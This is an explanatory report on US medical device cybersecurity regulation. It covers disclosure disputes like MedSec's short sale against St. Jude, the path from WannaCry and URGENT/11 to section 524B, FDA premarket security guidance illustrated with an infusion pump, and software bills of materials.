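The first argument for MedSec's approach is that private reporting had a poor record. Rios waited more than a year for a public warning about the LifeCare pump, and Radcliffe said Medtronic ignored him. St. Jude, by contrast, patched the flaw in its monitor within five months of the Muddy Waters report. A short sale can also pay for long and expensive research that no manufacturer has commissioned. A short seller who gets the facts wrong also risks a lawsuit. St. Jude's suit led the defendants to have outside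 experts reproduce the attack, but nobody was able to do the same for Barnaby Jack's claims about heart implants.

The objection is that a short seller makes money when investors panic, whether or not patients are in danger. Robert Graham, a security expert, wrote that Muddy Waters had designed its report to scare investors and that it was "full of misleading details and outright lies". The arrangement also gives researchers a reason not to tell the manufacturer about a flaw, since the flaw is worth little to a short seller once it is patched. Patients with St. Jude implants heard about the alleged flaws months before they could get a fix, and had no easy way to tell which claims were sound.

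The share price is weak evidence that the market disciplined St. Jude. By the following Monday the shares were only 3% below their pre-report level, according to Pressman, and Abbott still completed its $25 billion purchase of the company in January. The government investigation probably put more pressure on St. Jude than its investors did.

The later confirmations show that MedSec had found real flaws, but not that it had to publish them this way. MedSec did not try reporting them to St. Jude and the FDA with a fixed publication date, which might have failed but would have given the company time to prepare a patch without letting it delay indefinitely.

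Fu later served as the FDA's first director of medical device security, from 2021 to 2022, according to Northeastern Global News (2025). MedSec became a device security consultancy. In April 2025, Fu and MedSec's chief executive, Michelle Jump, testified to a House subcommittee about legacy devices, which are too old to be protected against current threats. Jump's written testimony appears in *Aging Technology, Emerging Threats* (Jump, 2025).

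### WannaCry, URGENT/11 and SweynTooth

In May 2017 WannaCry, ransomware that encrypted victims' files and demanded payment to restore them, spread around the world through computers running Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. USDM's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* reports that WannaCry affected old and unmanaged medical devices, delayed treatment and led to cancelled procedures.

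WannaCry was the kind of untargeted threat the FDA had warned about in 2005. Unlike the researchers' demonstrations, it disrupted patient care. A hospital could do little to protect an old scanner if the manufacturer offered no patch or if nobody knew what software it ran.

In April 2018 the FDA said it would consider asking for new powers to deal with both problems. According to RAPS, manufacturers would have to design devices that could be patched and give the FDA a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a product's software components. An FDA spokesperson told SecurityWeek that these powers would address challenges hospitals had faced in attacks "such as WannaCry". Later that year the FDA announced draft premarket guidance, which it never finalised, that would recommend a similar list covering both software and hardware.

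Two sets of vulnerabilities then showed how far a flaw in one component could spread. In 2019 researchers announced URGENT/11, a group of 11 vulnerabilities in networking software developed by a company called Interpeak. Several operating systems for embedded computers (small computers built into other products) included this software, and some infusion pumps, patient monitors and imaging systems ran on those operating systems. A manufacturer could therefore sell a device with these flaws without having dealt with Interpeak. The second set, SweynTooth, followed in early 2020 and affected several chip suppliers' software for Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range radio standard that some pacemakers, glucose monitors and insulin pumps use.

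USDM, a consultancy that sells compliance services, describes WannaCry, URGENT/11 and SweynTooth as incidents that led to section 524B. WannaCry was an attack, while URGENT/11 and SweynTooth were vulnerabilities found by researchers, like those Rios and MedSec had found, but they affected many manufacturers' products. A warning about one model of pump was no longer enough, because each manufacturer first had to work out whether it used the affected component. The Log4j flaw caused the same problem in December 2021.

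In April 2022 the FDA issued a new draft of its premarket guidance. It recommended that manufacturers document every software component, manage the risks each one brought and set up a process for coordinated vulnerability disclosure (Dempsey, 2022). These were still only recommendations, and *Medical Device Security Offers Proving Ground for Cybersecurity Action* noted that even the ability to receive patches was optional (Dempsey, 2022).

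### From the PATCH Act to section 524B

By then Congress was considering binding rules. Representative Michael Burgess introduced the Protecting and Transforming Cyber Health Care (PATCH) Act in the House on 15 March 2022 (*PATCH Act of 2022*, 2022), and Senators Bill Cassidy and Tammy Baldwin introduced a Senate version. About two weeks after the House bill, the FDA requested similar powers in its annual budget proposal. Its *Executive Summary of FY 2023 Legislative Proposals* said that no statute expressly required manufacturers to address cybersecurity, either before or after sale.

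Dempsey thought the FDA already had the authority, because its duty to ensure that devices are safe and effective covers security too. The FDA's guidance offers some support for this view, since it says, as GAO later noted, that a device may violate federal law if the manufacturer leaves its vulnerabilities unfixed. But a general safety duty is harder to enforce than an explicit requirement. In June 2022, the Supreme Court also made it riskier for agencies to rely on broad powers when it required "clear congressional authorization" for rules on certain major questions in *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency*.

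In May a House committee put the device security provisions into a larger bill. Health-ISAC (2022), a group through which health organisations share information on threats, called the wording "nearly identical" to the PATCH Act. The bill would renew the FDA's power to fund its reviews partly through user fees from drug and device manufacturers. That power was due to expire on 30 September, so Congress was almost certain to renew it. The House passed the bill 392 to 28 on 8 June. Later that month the American Hospital Association, which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health organisations, wrote to the two senators in support of the PATCH Act (*AHA Writes to Senate in Support of The PATCH Act*, 2022).

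The provisions then stalled in the Senate. In July Senator Richard Burr introduced a renewal bill with no additions, arguing that such additions undermined the purpose of the user fee programmes, according to RAPS. In September Congress renewed the fees for five years without the security provisions or others on, for example, cosmetics and planned changes to AI devices. Frank Pallone, who chaired the House committee, blamed Senate Republican leaders for blocking an agreement between the parties (House Energy and Commerce Committee (2022)).

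Congress returned to device security three months later in a $1.7 trillion spending bill, which President Biden signed on 29 December 2022. The bill added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. According to Dempsey's *One Small Legislative Step for Cybersecurity* (2023), this was the first time since 2005 that Congress had expressly authorised an agency to regulate the cybersecurity of private systems.

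The final text was narrower than the House bill. The House bill defined a cyber device as one that contained software, could connect to the internet *or* had features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats. Under the statute, a device must meet all three conditions. The House bill would also have put the SBOM in the device's labelling, so an inaccurate list could have exposed the manufacturer to a charge of misbranding. The statute requires only that the manufacturer give the list to the FDA. Dempsey, who had no inside knowledge of the negotiations, assumed that industry had influenced the changes but did not think they had weakened the law substantially.

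A larger gap concerned devices already on the market. The FDA had asked for the power to require manufacturers to show that these devices were secure. Paul, Weiss' *Omnibus Appropriations Bill Breaks Ground with Cybersecurity Requirements for IoT Medical Devices* (2023) explains that the new requirements apply only to future premarket submissions. Congress therefore left out the devices that had prompted many of the warnings.

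Section 524B took effect on 29 March 2023, but the FDA gave manufacturers time to adjust. In *Cybersecurity in medical devices*, its guidance on refusing submissions, the FDA said it generally would not refuse a submission solely because the new cybersecurity information was missing. That policy ended on 1 October 2023, according to *CDRH Recognizes 10-Year Anniversary of Cybersecurity Program* (Schwartz, 2023). After that, the FDA could refuse to begin reviewing an incomplete submission. It also replaced the 2014 premarket guidance with a final version of the 2022 draft.

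### What prompted each rule

The attacks came before the rules but may not have caused them. A malware outbreak, an audit or manufacturers' desire for clear requirements could also explain why the FDA or Congress acted when it did.

A GAO audit best explains the timing of the 2014 premarket guidance, since the FDA published its draft nine months after GAO recommended a plan. The demonstrations mattered indirectly, by helping to prompt the audit. The link to Rios's research is more direct for the Symbiq pump, because the FDA and Homeland Security both cited it when they warned hospitals. Hospira's troubles may also have encouraged the 2016 guidance on marketed devices, but the only evidence is that the draft appeared six months after the Symbiq warning.

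WannaCry best explains the powers that the FDA sought in 2018. The FDA's spokesperson made the connection, and the content of the request fits it. Researchers had mostly shown that implants and pumps accepted commands from strangers, a problem that calls for authentication. WannaCry exploited outdated software that hospitals could not always patch or even identify, and the FDA asked for patchable devices and lists of components. An agency seeking new powers has an incentive to cite a famous disaster, but the FDA also based its 2022 request to Congress on ransomware and other malware in healthcare, and did not mention any researcher's demonstration. The American Hospital Association (2022) also cited WannaCry when explaining its support for the PATCH Act.

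The legislative calendar helps explain why Congress waited more than five years after WannaCry to act. Congress renews the FDA's user fees every five years, and it had last done so in August 2017, before the FDA asked for the new powers. The next renewal, in 2022, gave supporters a bill that Congress could hardly refuse to pass. The Senate stripped out the security provisions, but the spending bill, which was also hard to refuse, gave supporters another chance. Dempsey credited the FDA's budget request with getting the provision moving, but the PATCH Act was already in the House by then, and the FDA had first raised the idea four years earlier.

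The statute led the FDA to refuse incomplete submissions, but the idea came from an audit. In 2018 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services recommended that the FDA add cybersecurity documents to the checklist it uses when deciding whether to accept a submission. The Advanced Medical Technology Association (AdvaMed) supported the recommendations and said they would bring more "transparency and predictability" to premarket review. Its support is decent evidence that manufacturers wanted to know what reviewers expected, but weaker evidence that they wanted a statute. Nothing suggests that their wishes determined when Congress passed one.

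Section 524B became law fourteen years after the 2008 defibrillator study. In the intervening years, demonstrations persuaded officials that deliberate attacks were possible and led to warnings, patches and at least one audit. The demonstrations alone did not produce a binding requirement, which came after malware had disrupted hospitals, the FDA had asked for specific powers and supporters had found a bill that could include them. The demonstrations may still have made the statute easier to write, because Congress could leave the technical details to an agency that had been working on device security guidance for years.

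## Security review before a device is sold

### Which devices the statute covers

Section 524B (*Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* in the U.S. Code) applies to anyone, normally the manufacturer, who sends the FDA a 510(k), a De Novo request, a PMA application or one of two rarer kinds of submission for a "cyber device". The statute doesn't cover devices that need no submission, including most Class I devices, even if they connect to the internet. The FDA can also exempt types of device by publishing a list of them.

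A cyber device has to meet three conditions:

1. It includes software that the manufacturer has validated, installed or authorised.
2. It has the ability to connect to the internet.
3. It has technological characteristics that could be vulnerable to cyber threats.

The first condition covers most modern electronic devices, because the FDA counts firmware (software stored in the hardware) and programmable logic as software. The third excludes few devices, since almost any connected device with software could be vulnerable to some cybersecurity threat. Whether a device is covered therefore depends mostly on the second condition.

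The FDA interprets that condition broadly in its premarket guidance of February 2026, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*. A device counts if it can connect "whether intentionally or unintentionally, through any means". Wi-Fi and Bluetooth qualify, and so does a USB port, even if only a technician uses it for a few minutes. Magnetic induction, which some implants use to exchange data with a programming device at very short range, also qualifies, so a defibrillator that communicates only with a wand on the patient's chest could be a cyber device.

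The FDA argues that if a device can connect to the internet, someone may connect it even if the manufacturer didn't intend it, and cites WannaCry as evidence. The argument is a good reason to worry about USB ports, since a technician's laptop can carry malware to a device that has never been online, but it is less convincing as an interpretation of the words "connect to the internet". A manufacturer could dispute that interpretation, but would have to persuade the FDA itself.

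### Statutory duties and FDA recommendations

Paragraph (b) of the statute requires manufacturers to submit a plan for handling flaws found after sale, maintain processes that keep the device secure (including by supplying patches), and provide a software bill of materials (SBOM). It also allows the FDA to add requirements by regulation. So far the agency has explained the existing requirements mainly through guidance.

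| Subject | Section 524B requires | The February 2026 guidance recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found after sale | A plan to monitor, identify and address them, including coordinated vulnerability disclosure | Responsible staff, periodic testing and a timeline for patches |
| Security of the device and related systems | Processes that provide "reasonable assurance" of security, and patches after sale | A threat model, a security risk assessment, four architecture views and test reports |
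| Software components | An SBOM | Details of how long each supplier will support its component |
| Information for users | Nothing | Instructions for secure setup, a list of network ports and similar details in the labelling |

"Related systems" include the manufacturer's update servers and the device's connections to hospital networks. The statute does not define "reasonable assurance", so most of the technical detail is in the nonbinding guidance.

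The FDA replaced the June 2025 version of this guidance on 3 February 2026, but changed little of substance. The law firm DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA wanted the guidance to match its new quality rules, which incorporate an international standard for how manufacturers manage design and production. It also notes that the guidance does not mandate specific technical measures. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026), written by three lawyers, still advises manufacturers to check their practices against the guidance, since the FDA means it to help them meet their statutory obligations.

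### A threat model for an infusion pump

Suppose a manufacturer has designed a new infusion pump for hospitals. The pump joins the hospital's Wi-Fi network and gets its drug library from a hospital server and its software updates from the manufacturer. It also has a USB port for technicians. The manufacturer plans to submit a 510(k), with one of its own older pumps as the predicate.

The manufacturer starts with a threat model, an organised account of how someone could attack the pump and the systems around it, and of what would prevent or limit each attack. The FDA recommends assuming that an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or replay messages. Under that assumption, the manufacturer cannot argue that the pump is safe because only hospital staff can reach it. Hospira's LifeCare pump, for example, let anyone on the hospital's network replace its drug library.

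The threat model also covers the time before and after the pump is in use. A supplier's component may arrive with a vulnerability, or a hospital may sell an old pump that still stores its network password. Manufacturers can choose their threat modelling method, but the FDA wants them to explain the choice.

The manufacturer then chooses controls. Several of the FDA's recommendations match weaknesses that researchers had demonstrated:

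- Critical commands should include protection against replays, such as a number that works only once. The defibrillator in the 2008 study had no such protection.
- Where an unauthenticated command could cause harm, the device should also require a physical action, such as pressing a switch. St. Jude's defibrillators accepted shock commands from across a room.
- An attacker who fully compromises one device should not be able to obtain the keys to others. This rules out storing a master key on every pump.

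### Exploitability instead of past frequency

Safety engineers usually rate a hazard by how severe the harm would be and how likely it is. The FDA considers it impossible to estimate the likelihood of a cyber incident from historical data or modelling, for much the same reason that years of safe use reveal little about a future attacker. The agency therefore recommends a separate security risk assessment based on exploitability, meaning how easily someone could exploit a vulnerability and by what technical means.

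For example, the pump might restart whenever it receives a drug library with a particular formatting error. If the hospital's software produces such a file once every few years, the risk might be acceptable in an ordinary safety assessment. But an attacker could send the file to every pump repeatedly. The security assessment therefore covers what the attacker would need, which here is access to the network and knowledge of the error.

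The manufacturer could make the pump reject any library without a valid digital signature, which lets the pump check cryptographically that the file came from a permitted source and hasn't been altered. The attacker would then also need the signing key or a way around the check. The manufacturer scores the risk before and after adding this control, and tells the FDA how it calculated the scores and which scores it considers acceptable.

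If a manufacturer doesn't know how hard an attack would be, it can assume the worst case and add suitable controls. If it chooses a milder rating, it has to justify that rating for the device's whole life. The FDA expects flaws to become easier to exploit over time, so one that a skilled tester can barely exploit today may be exploitable by many attackers in ten years. Manufacturers should design out any vulnerability listed in the federal government's catalogue of flaws that attackers already exploit.

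Exploitability scores are judgements, and the FDA does not prescribe a single formula for them. A manufacturer that wants to avoid a redesign has a reason to rate an attack as difficult, so the reviewer has to examine the scoring method as well as the result. But relying on how often attacks had happened would have been worse, because it would have given a safe rating to every implant and pump that researchers had broken into.

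### The four architecture views

The FDA also recommends at least four kinds of "architecture view", which combine diagrams with explanatory text. These should let a reviewer follow data, code and commands between any two parts of the system and see what protects them along the way.

The **global system view** shows the pump and everything it connects to, including the drug library server, the update server and the hospital network. It should also cover unused connections, since an attacker may be able to use a port the manufacturer forgot.

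The **multi-patient harm view** explains how the system would prevent or respond to an attack on many devices at once. The FDA gives the example of bedside monitors that all restart together, leaving too few staff to watch every patient. For the pump, the obvious danger is a malicious drug library that reaches every ward. Assessing one pump at a time could miss this danger, because nurses can replace one faulty pump much more easily than 300.

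The **updatability and patchability view** shows the path a software update takes from the manufacturer's server to the pump. The update crosses a hospital network that the manufacturer does not control, so the design has to protect it along the whole route.

**Security use case views** cover each function through which an attack could affect safety or effectiveness, such as programming a dose, delivering it or sounding an alarm. They also cover the device's different states, such as standby and power-on, because a pump may be less well protected while it starts up. Functions with the same security assessment can share a view.

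The amount of detail depends on the device. A product with a single USB port may need only one of each of the first three views and a few use cases, while a networked pump will need many more. A manufacturer can leave out a view that does not fit its device if it explains why.

### Testing the pump

The manufacturer must then show that its controls work. Ordinary software testing mainly checks that the pump performs its intended functions, such as delivering 5 millilitres an hour when a nurse requests it. Security testing also looks for unintended behaviour.

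In fuzz testing, testers send large numbers of malformed or unexpected inputs and watch for crashes or other wrong behaviour. This might find the formatting error that restarts the pump. Vulnerability testing also includes scanning for known flaws, searching the code for built-in or easily guessed passwords, and checking whether an attacker could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack.

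Penetration testers try to break into a device as an attacker would. The FDA recommends that their report state the test's scope, duration, methods and findings, along with the testers' expertise. These details matter because "no serious findings" is weak evidence that a pump is secure if the testers spent two days on it and never tested its update server.

The report should also state how independent the testers were of the pump's developers. The FDA accepts independent testers from inside the company, but says that outside testers may sometimes be necessary. If the manufacturer hires an outside firm, it should submit that firm's original report, which makes it harder to leave out embarrassing findings. The manufacturer should also justify any decision to leave a flaw unfixed or to delay the fix until a later release. These safeguards help, but the manufacturer still pays the testers and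 can influence what they examine.

The FDA recommends further testing at regular intervals after release, for instance every year. Advice on good practice is still developing. In June 2026 the Medical Device Innovation Consortium, a partnership between government and industry, published a white paper on penetration testing, which the FDA lists on its cybersecurity page.

### What a reviewer can refuse

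The FDA can delay a device over an incomplete submission before it judges the device's security. Since October 2023, manufacturers have had to file nearly all 510(k) submissions through an electronic template. According to the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the agency puts a submission on hold if the cybersecurity section lacks accurate answers or the relevant attachments. The manufacturer can then correct the submission.

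The FDA can reject a complete submission if it doesn't show that the device is secure enough. In one FDA example, alarm software for a central nursing station lacks the encryption needed to protect against a recently identified threat, so it carries more risk than its predicate. The reviewer may ask for more performance data. If that data is inadequate, the FDA would probably find that the software is not substantially equivalent to the predicate, because nurses rely on the alarms to monitor patients and an attack could make the alarms inaccurate.

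The FDA considers how threats and technology have changed since the predicate device went on sale, which partly makes up for the 510(k) route's reliance on old devices. A manufacturer can't assume that a new infusion pump may accept unsigned drug libraries just because its predicate did.

Section 524B requires manufacturers to provide security information, but it doesn't spell out when poor security should keep a device off the market. To refuse a device on those grounds, the FDA relies on an accompanying provision that preserves its authority over safety and effectiveness. Under that provision, this authority may include ensuring "reasonable assurance of the cybersecurity" of certain devices. The agency concludes that it can consider security when deciding on any of the main submissions. This seems a fair reading, since a pump is unsafe if an attacker can change its dose.

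In a 510(k) review, reviewers judge the security evidence but do not decide whether the manufacturer complies with the quality rules in general. They work largely from the manufacturer's own documents, and the FDA does not require source code.

### Reviewing later changes

Some changes to a marketed device need a new submission, and section 524B then applies even if the FDA authorised the original device before March 2023. This may give manufacturers a reason to postpone improvements to older devices, though there is no clear evidence that this happens. *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, noted that the 2025 guidance did not address legacy devices.

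The FDA asks for different amounts of evidence depending on how a device has changed. A new wireless connection, a different encryption method or a new way of delivering updates may affect security, so the manufacturer should provide the full documentation. Changes to materials or sterilisation are unlikely to affect security. The FDA puts a change to an algorithm in the same group, as long as the software's architecture, structure and connectivity stay the same.

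Suppose the manufacturer improves the calculation the pump uses to detect a blocked tube. The pump still has the same ports, accepts the same messages and checks them with the same keys, so an attacker probably gains no new way in. Repeating the whole review would take time and reveal little. The manufacturer can instead refer to its earlier plan and summarise any changes to it, provide an SBOM, and state whether the pump has critical vulnerabilities that could cause unacceptable risk. It should also describe how it has fixed any such vulnerabilities since the last authorisation. The FDA can still raise known security concerns about the device.

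This reasoning is less reliable when the algorithm is a trained model. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* warns that machine learning adds attack surfaces, or points where a system can be attacked, beyond those of traditional software. *Cybersecurity of AI medical devices* (Biasin, Kamenjašević and Ludvigsen, 2022) discusses data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training data. A manufacturer could retrain a model on poisoned data without changing any of the device's connections. The FDA says only that algorithm changes are "in general" unlikely to affect security, so a reviewer could ask for more, but a manufacturer following the list literally might not check for poisoned data.

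### Europe and the international principles

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 also combines binding but general requirements with more detailed guidance. Manufacturers must develop software according to the state of the art, taking information security into account, and set minimum IT security measures, including protection against unauthorised access. Biasin and colleagues describe the guidance, issued by the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, as a comprehensive but nonbinding overview of what manufacturers must do about security to comply with the Regulation.

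Section 524B is more specific on some points, since it expressly requires an SBOM and a procedure for coordinated disclosure. However, the Regulation's security requirements also cover devices that cannot connect to the internet. Under the Regulation, most higher-risk devices are assessed before sale by private organisations called notified bodies rather than by a central agency like the FDA.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of regulators that includes the FDA and the EU, published *Principles and Practices for Medical Device Cybersecurity* in March 2020. The document's main principles are international harmonisation, security throughout a product's life, shared responsibility and information sharing. The principles are not binding, but the FDA says its recommendations generally align with or expand on the forum's advice on security before sale. A manufacturer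 can therefore probably reuse much of its security work in several markets, although it still needs separate authorisations.

### Paperwork, small firms and changing threats

Critics can fairly object to the amount of paperwork. The FDA's premarket guidance has grown from seven pages in 2014 to 60 in 2026, and a manufacturer could produce thorough diagrams of a pump that is still badly built. The FDA replies that documentation should increase with risk, so a simple thermometer with no connections needs much less than a networked pump, and that manufacturers need not duplicate existing documents. This only partly answers the objection, because the agency recommends every type of document for all devices with potential cybersecurity risks and mainly varies the breadth. Test reports answer it better, because they record what happened when someone tried to break the product.

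In its Federal Register notice on the June 2025 guidance, the FDA called the update "deregulatory" and said it contained no new collection of information under federal paperwork law. This administrative classification doesn't show how many hours manufacturers spend on a submission.

The cost probably falls hardest on small firms. A threat model for a networked pump takes similar work whether the firm expects to sell 200 pumps or 200,000, and a company with five engineers may have nobody independent enough to test the product. The FDA did not estimate the cost to such firms in its notice. Small firms can propose cheaper methods that still satisfy the law, and can ask the FDA for feedback before submitting. Waiving the review for them would be hard to justify, because an insecure pump is just as dangerous to a patient whatever the size of its maker.

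A more basic problem is that the FDA reviews a device at one moment, while attackers keep finding new methods. The agency acknowledges that security controls may become less effective and that threats "cannot be eliminated". Premarket review has limits outside security too. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* reports on a study in the medical journal JAMA that found that more than a third of high-risk therapeutic devices approved in a ten-year period were later subject to serious recalls. The recalled devices shared no consistent characteristics that would have made them easy to identify in advance. This suggests that even the FDA's more demanding reviews miss many problems.

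The FDA reviews the manufacturer's ability to respond to flaws found after sale, as well as the device's current defences. Reviewers can check whether a pump accepts secure updates, whether the manufacturer has a plan for handling new flaws and whether it can replace a component that its supplier abandons. A pump without a secure way to receive updates would be difficult to fix later. But the plan's value depends on what the manufacturer does once hospitals are using the pump, which reviewers can't confirm before sale.

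## Software bills of materials

### Which devices contained IPnet?

A manufacturer's plan for handling new flaws does little good if nobody knows which devices have them. The URGENT/11 flaws, for example, were in IPnet, networking software that Interpeak licensed to several operating system vendors before Wind River bought Interpeak in 2006, according to SecurityWeek. The FDA warned that some manufacturers had licences to keep using IPnet even though its original vendor might no longer support it.

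Even the operating system vendors couldn't always tell who had the flaws. *Interpeak IPnet TCP/IP Stack (Update E)*, an advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), includes several of their answers. Microsoft had never released its ThreadX operating system with IPnet, but warned that some hardware makers might have combined the two. The TRON Forum publishes only a specification for the ITRON operating system, so every user had to check their own product. CISA added another affected manufacturer to the advisory in September 2024, almost five years after first publishing it.

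The FDA asked manufacturers to work with hospitals to identify the affected devices. A hospital could read the make and model on a pump's label but had no way to see what software it ran. With an SBOM for each device, the hospital could have searched the SBOMs for "IPnet" instead of asking every manufacturer.

### The minimum fields

The current US baseline is CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which CISA and partner agencies from several countries published on 29 July 2026 after consulting on a draft in 2025. It replaces a 2021 list from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce. The new baseline has 17 data fields, ten of them new:

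| | Kept or revised from 2021 | New in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| About each component | Name, producer, version, identifiers, relationship to other components | Licence, hash value, hash algorithm |
| About the SBOM itself | Author, timestamp | Author's signature, SBOM version, format name, format version, tool name, tool version, generation context |

A hash value is a short code computed from a file. If someone alters the file, the code changes, so a hash helps confirm that a component is the one on the list. The generation context records what the author made the SBOM from, such as source code or the finished program.

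The 2021 baseline covered only top-level components, so a list might include an operating system but omit the IPnet software inside it. The 2026 version covers every component, including components of components. If information is missing, the author should state whether it is unknown or deliberately withheld. The baseline applies to all software, though AI systems may need further fields. It creates no new legal requirements.

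The FDA recommends that a medical device's software bill of materials also give each component's level of support, such as "actively maintained" or "abandoned", and the date when support ends. These fields could have marked IPnet as a risk before anyone found the URGENT/11 flaws. The manufacturer should also identify the known vulnerabilities in its components and assess the risk from each one.

The FDA's guidance predates CISA's new baseline and still refers manufacturers to an NTIA document from October 2021, so a manufacturer can follow the FDA's advice without supplying all of CISA's new fields.

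### Formats, names and VEX

A hospital's devices may contain many thousands of components, so computers have to be able to read the lists. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the software security organisation OWASP. CISA advises organisations to accept any widely used format that works with others. It dropped SWID tags, a third format, because they were not widely used.

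Names cause more trouble than formats. A person can guess that "Wind River" and "Wind River Systems" are the same company, but a search program may treat them as different. Standard identifiers help by combining details such as a component's source, name and version into one string that a program can look up in a vulnerability database. CISA acknowledges that no universal solution exists yet.

A device's SBOM can match an entry in a vulnerability database even when the device isn't at risk. A pump, for example, might include a flawed library without ever running the flawed part. The manufacturer can explain this in a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement, which gives a product's status for a particular vulnerability as affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. VEX statements are usually separate from the SBOM because new vulnerabilities keep appearing even when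 the device's software stays the same.

*A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou, 2025) points out that VEX is only a way of communicating a conclusion. Someone still has to analyse the product, and VEX moves that work from the customer to the producer. This makes sense for medical devices, since the manufacturer knows far more about the code than a hospital does. But the manufacturer has a commercial reason to conclude that its device is not affected, and the hospital can seldom check.

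### A hospital checks a new advisory

In this invented example, a hospital has 1,000 connected devices of 50 models. It has SBOMs for 40 of the models, which account for 800 devices. A new advisory reports a serious flaw in certain versions of NetStack, a fictional networking library. The hospital searches its SBOMs for those versions and finds them in 10 models, which account for 240 devices.

The table shows the true situation, which the hospital does not know when it starts:

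| True situation (invented numbers) | Models | Devices | Search result | After VEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitable, and the SBOM lists NetStack | 4 | 90 | Correct match | Still listed |
| Never runs the flawed code; manufacturer issued a VEX statement | 5 | 120 | False alarm | Removed |
| Never runs the flawed code; no VEX statement | 1 | 30 | False alarm | Still listed |
| Exploitable, but the SBOM calls the library "NS Network Suite" | 2 | 30 | Missed | Still missed |
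| Exploitable, but the SBOM omits the library | 1 | 20 | Missed | Still missed |
| Does not contain a flawed version | 27 | 510 | No match | No change |
| Hospital has no SBOM | 10 | 200 | Unknown | Unknown |

Only 90 of the 240 matching devices, or 37.5%, are exploitable. VEX removes 120 false alarms, which halves the number of devices staff have to investigate. Of the 120 that remain, 75% are exploitable.

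VEX has not helped the hospital find the devices it missed. Of the 800 devices with SBOMs, 140 are exploitable, and the search found 90 of those (64%). If someone realises that "NS Network Suite" is another name for NetStack, a second search will find 30 more, bringing the total to 86%. No search will find the last 20, because their SBOM doesn't list the library under any name. Their manufacturer could issue a VEX statement that the model is affected, but only if it knows the library is there. The hospital still has to contact the manufacturers of the 10 models without SBOMs.

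A false alarm wastes staff time and might lead a hospital to disconnect a safe pump. A miss is usually worse, because the hospital may do nothing. CISA wants customers to be able to treat a component's absence from an SBOM as evidence that a flaw in that component does not affect them. Here, that conclusion would be wrong for three models.

### From the healthcare trials to section 524B

A Department of Health and Human Services task force recommended SBOMs in June 2017, a month after WannaCry (Carmody, Coravos and colleagues, 2021, *Building resilient medical technology supply chains with a software bill of materials*). That November, the leaders of a House committee asked the department for a plan to introduce them across healthcare. In 2018 NTIA brought manufacturers and hospitals together to find out whether SBOMs would work in practice.

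NTIA's *Software Component Transparency* (2019) describes the first trial. Participants included the manufacturers Abbott, Philips and Siemens Healthineers, and hospital organisations such as the Mayo Clinic and NewYork-Presbyterian. The hospitals supplied inventories of their devices, and the manufacturers each picked one or two devices and produced SBOMs for them. Much of this work was manual. NTIA's *Briefing on MDM/HDO experience during execution* (2019) notes that some manufacturers, but not all, had a central record of the components in all their products.

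The hospitals loaded the SBOMs into their security tools and quickly identified components with known vulnerabilities. But there was no standard way to name components, so staff had to match some names by hand, and the results varied between hospitals. No manufacturer supplied information on how components depended on each other. The hospitals found no comprehensive database of unsupported software, and their equipment inventory systems could not import the SBOMs without changes. They accepted the SBOMs as accurate because they had no process for checking them.

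The participants concluded that manufacturers could produce SBOMs and hospitals could use them. The trial supports this, at least for a few devices and large hospitals with skilled security staff. It did not test whether SBOMs led hospitals to fix flaws sooner, and the people who judged its success had also run it.

NTIA's *Healthcare SBOM Proof of Concept* (2021) lists seven manufacturers and eight healthcare providers in the second trial. They worked on naming conventions and tried VEX, but did not get to three of their goals: component hashes, the CycloneDX format and a test in which a manufacturer took in SBOMs from its own suppliers. That test would have been particularly useful after URGENT/11, when the missing information was further up the supply chain. By 2024 the project's goals included automated sharing and a full VEX workflow, according to CISA's *Software Bill of Materials Healthcare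 Proof of Concept WG* (2024).

The FDA had raised the possibility of requiring SBOMs before the trials began, so the idea for the requirement in section 524B didn't come from them. But the trials weakened the argument that manufacturers couldn't comply. The FDA was also closely involved in the trials, and one of its staff led the drafting of the 2019 report.

The statute gives hospitals no right to the SBOM, but they can ask for it in the purchase contract, and SC Media reported that some were doing so. Sharing an SBOM may raise legal problems, though. NTIA's guide for hospitals lists legal and non-disclosure requirements among the first things that participants in a trial had to settle.

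### How accurate are SBOMs?

Developers often use automated tools to make SBOMs, and different tools can produce very different lists for the same software. In *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran six tools on 3,287 public software projects written in C or C++, Java and Python. They ran the tools in October 2024 and newer versions of them in October 2025, producing 55,444 SBOMs in total.

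In the first round, average agreement between pairs of tools on which packages a project contained was about 8% for C and C++, 13% for Java and 10% for Python. A year later, the figures were 7%, 9% and 8%. Average agreement between a tool and its own earlier version was only about 50%. A hospital comparing a device's old and new SBOMs might therefore see changes caused by the manufacturer's tool rather than by changes to the device.

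To measure accuracy, Wang and colleagues also compared the tools' results with a checked set of Python projects. The best tool found 58.5% of the packages that should have been on the list, though it produced usable SBOMs for only 36 projects, compared with 84 to 100 for the others. The next best found 43%, and one tool found none. Part of the problem was that the projects stated no version for about three quarters of the packages they depended on. *Mind the Gap* (2026) attributes differences between tools partly to ambiguities in the SBOM specifications.

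In a study of 2,414 public projects, Zhou and colleagues found that tools can produce much better results with "lock files", which record the exact version of every package that a project's developers installed. An ordinary project file may list only the packages the developers chose directly, with a range of acceptable versions. In one project, two tools found 5 of the 15 packages in such a file. After the researchers created a lock file, both tools found the same 32, including packages that the original 15 depended on.

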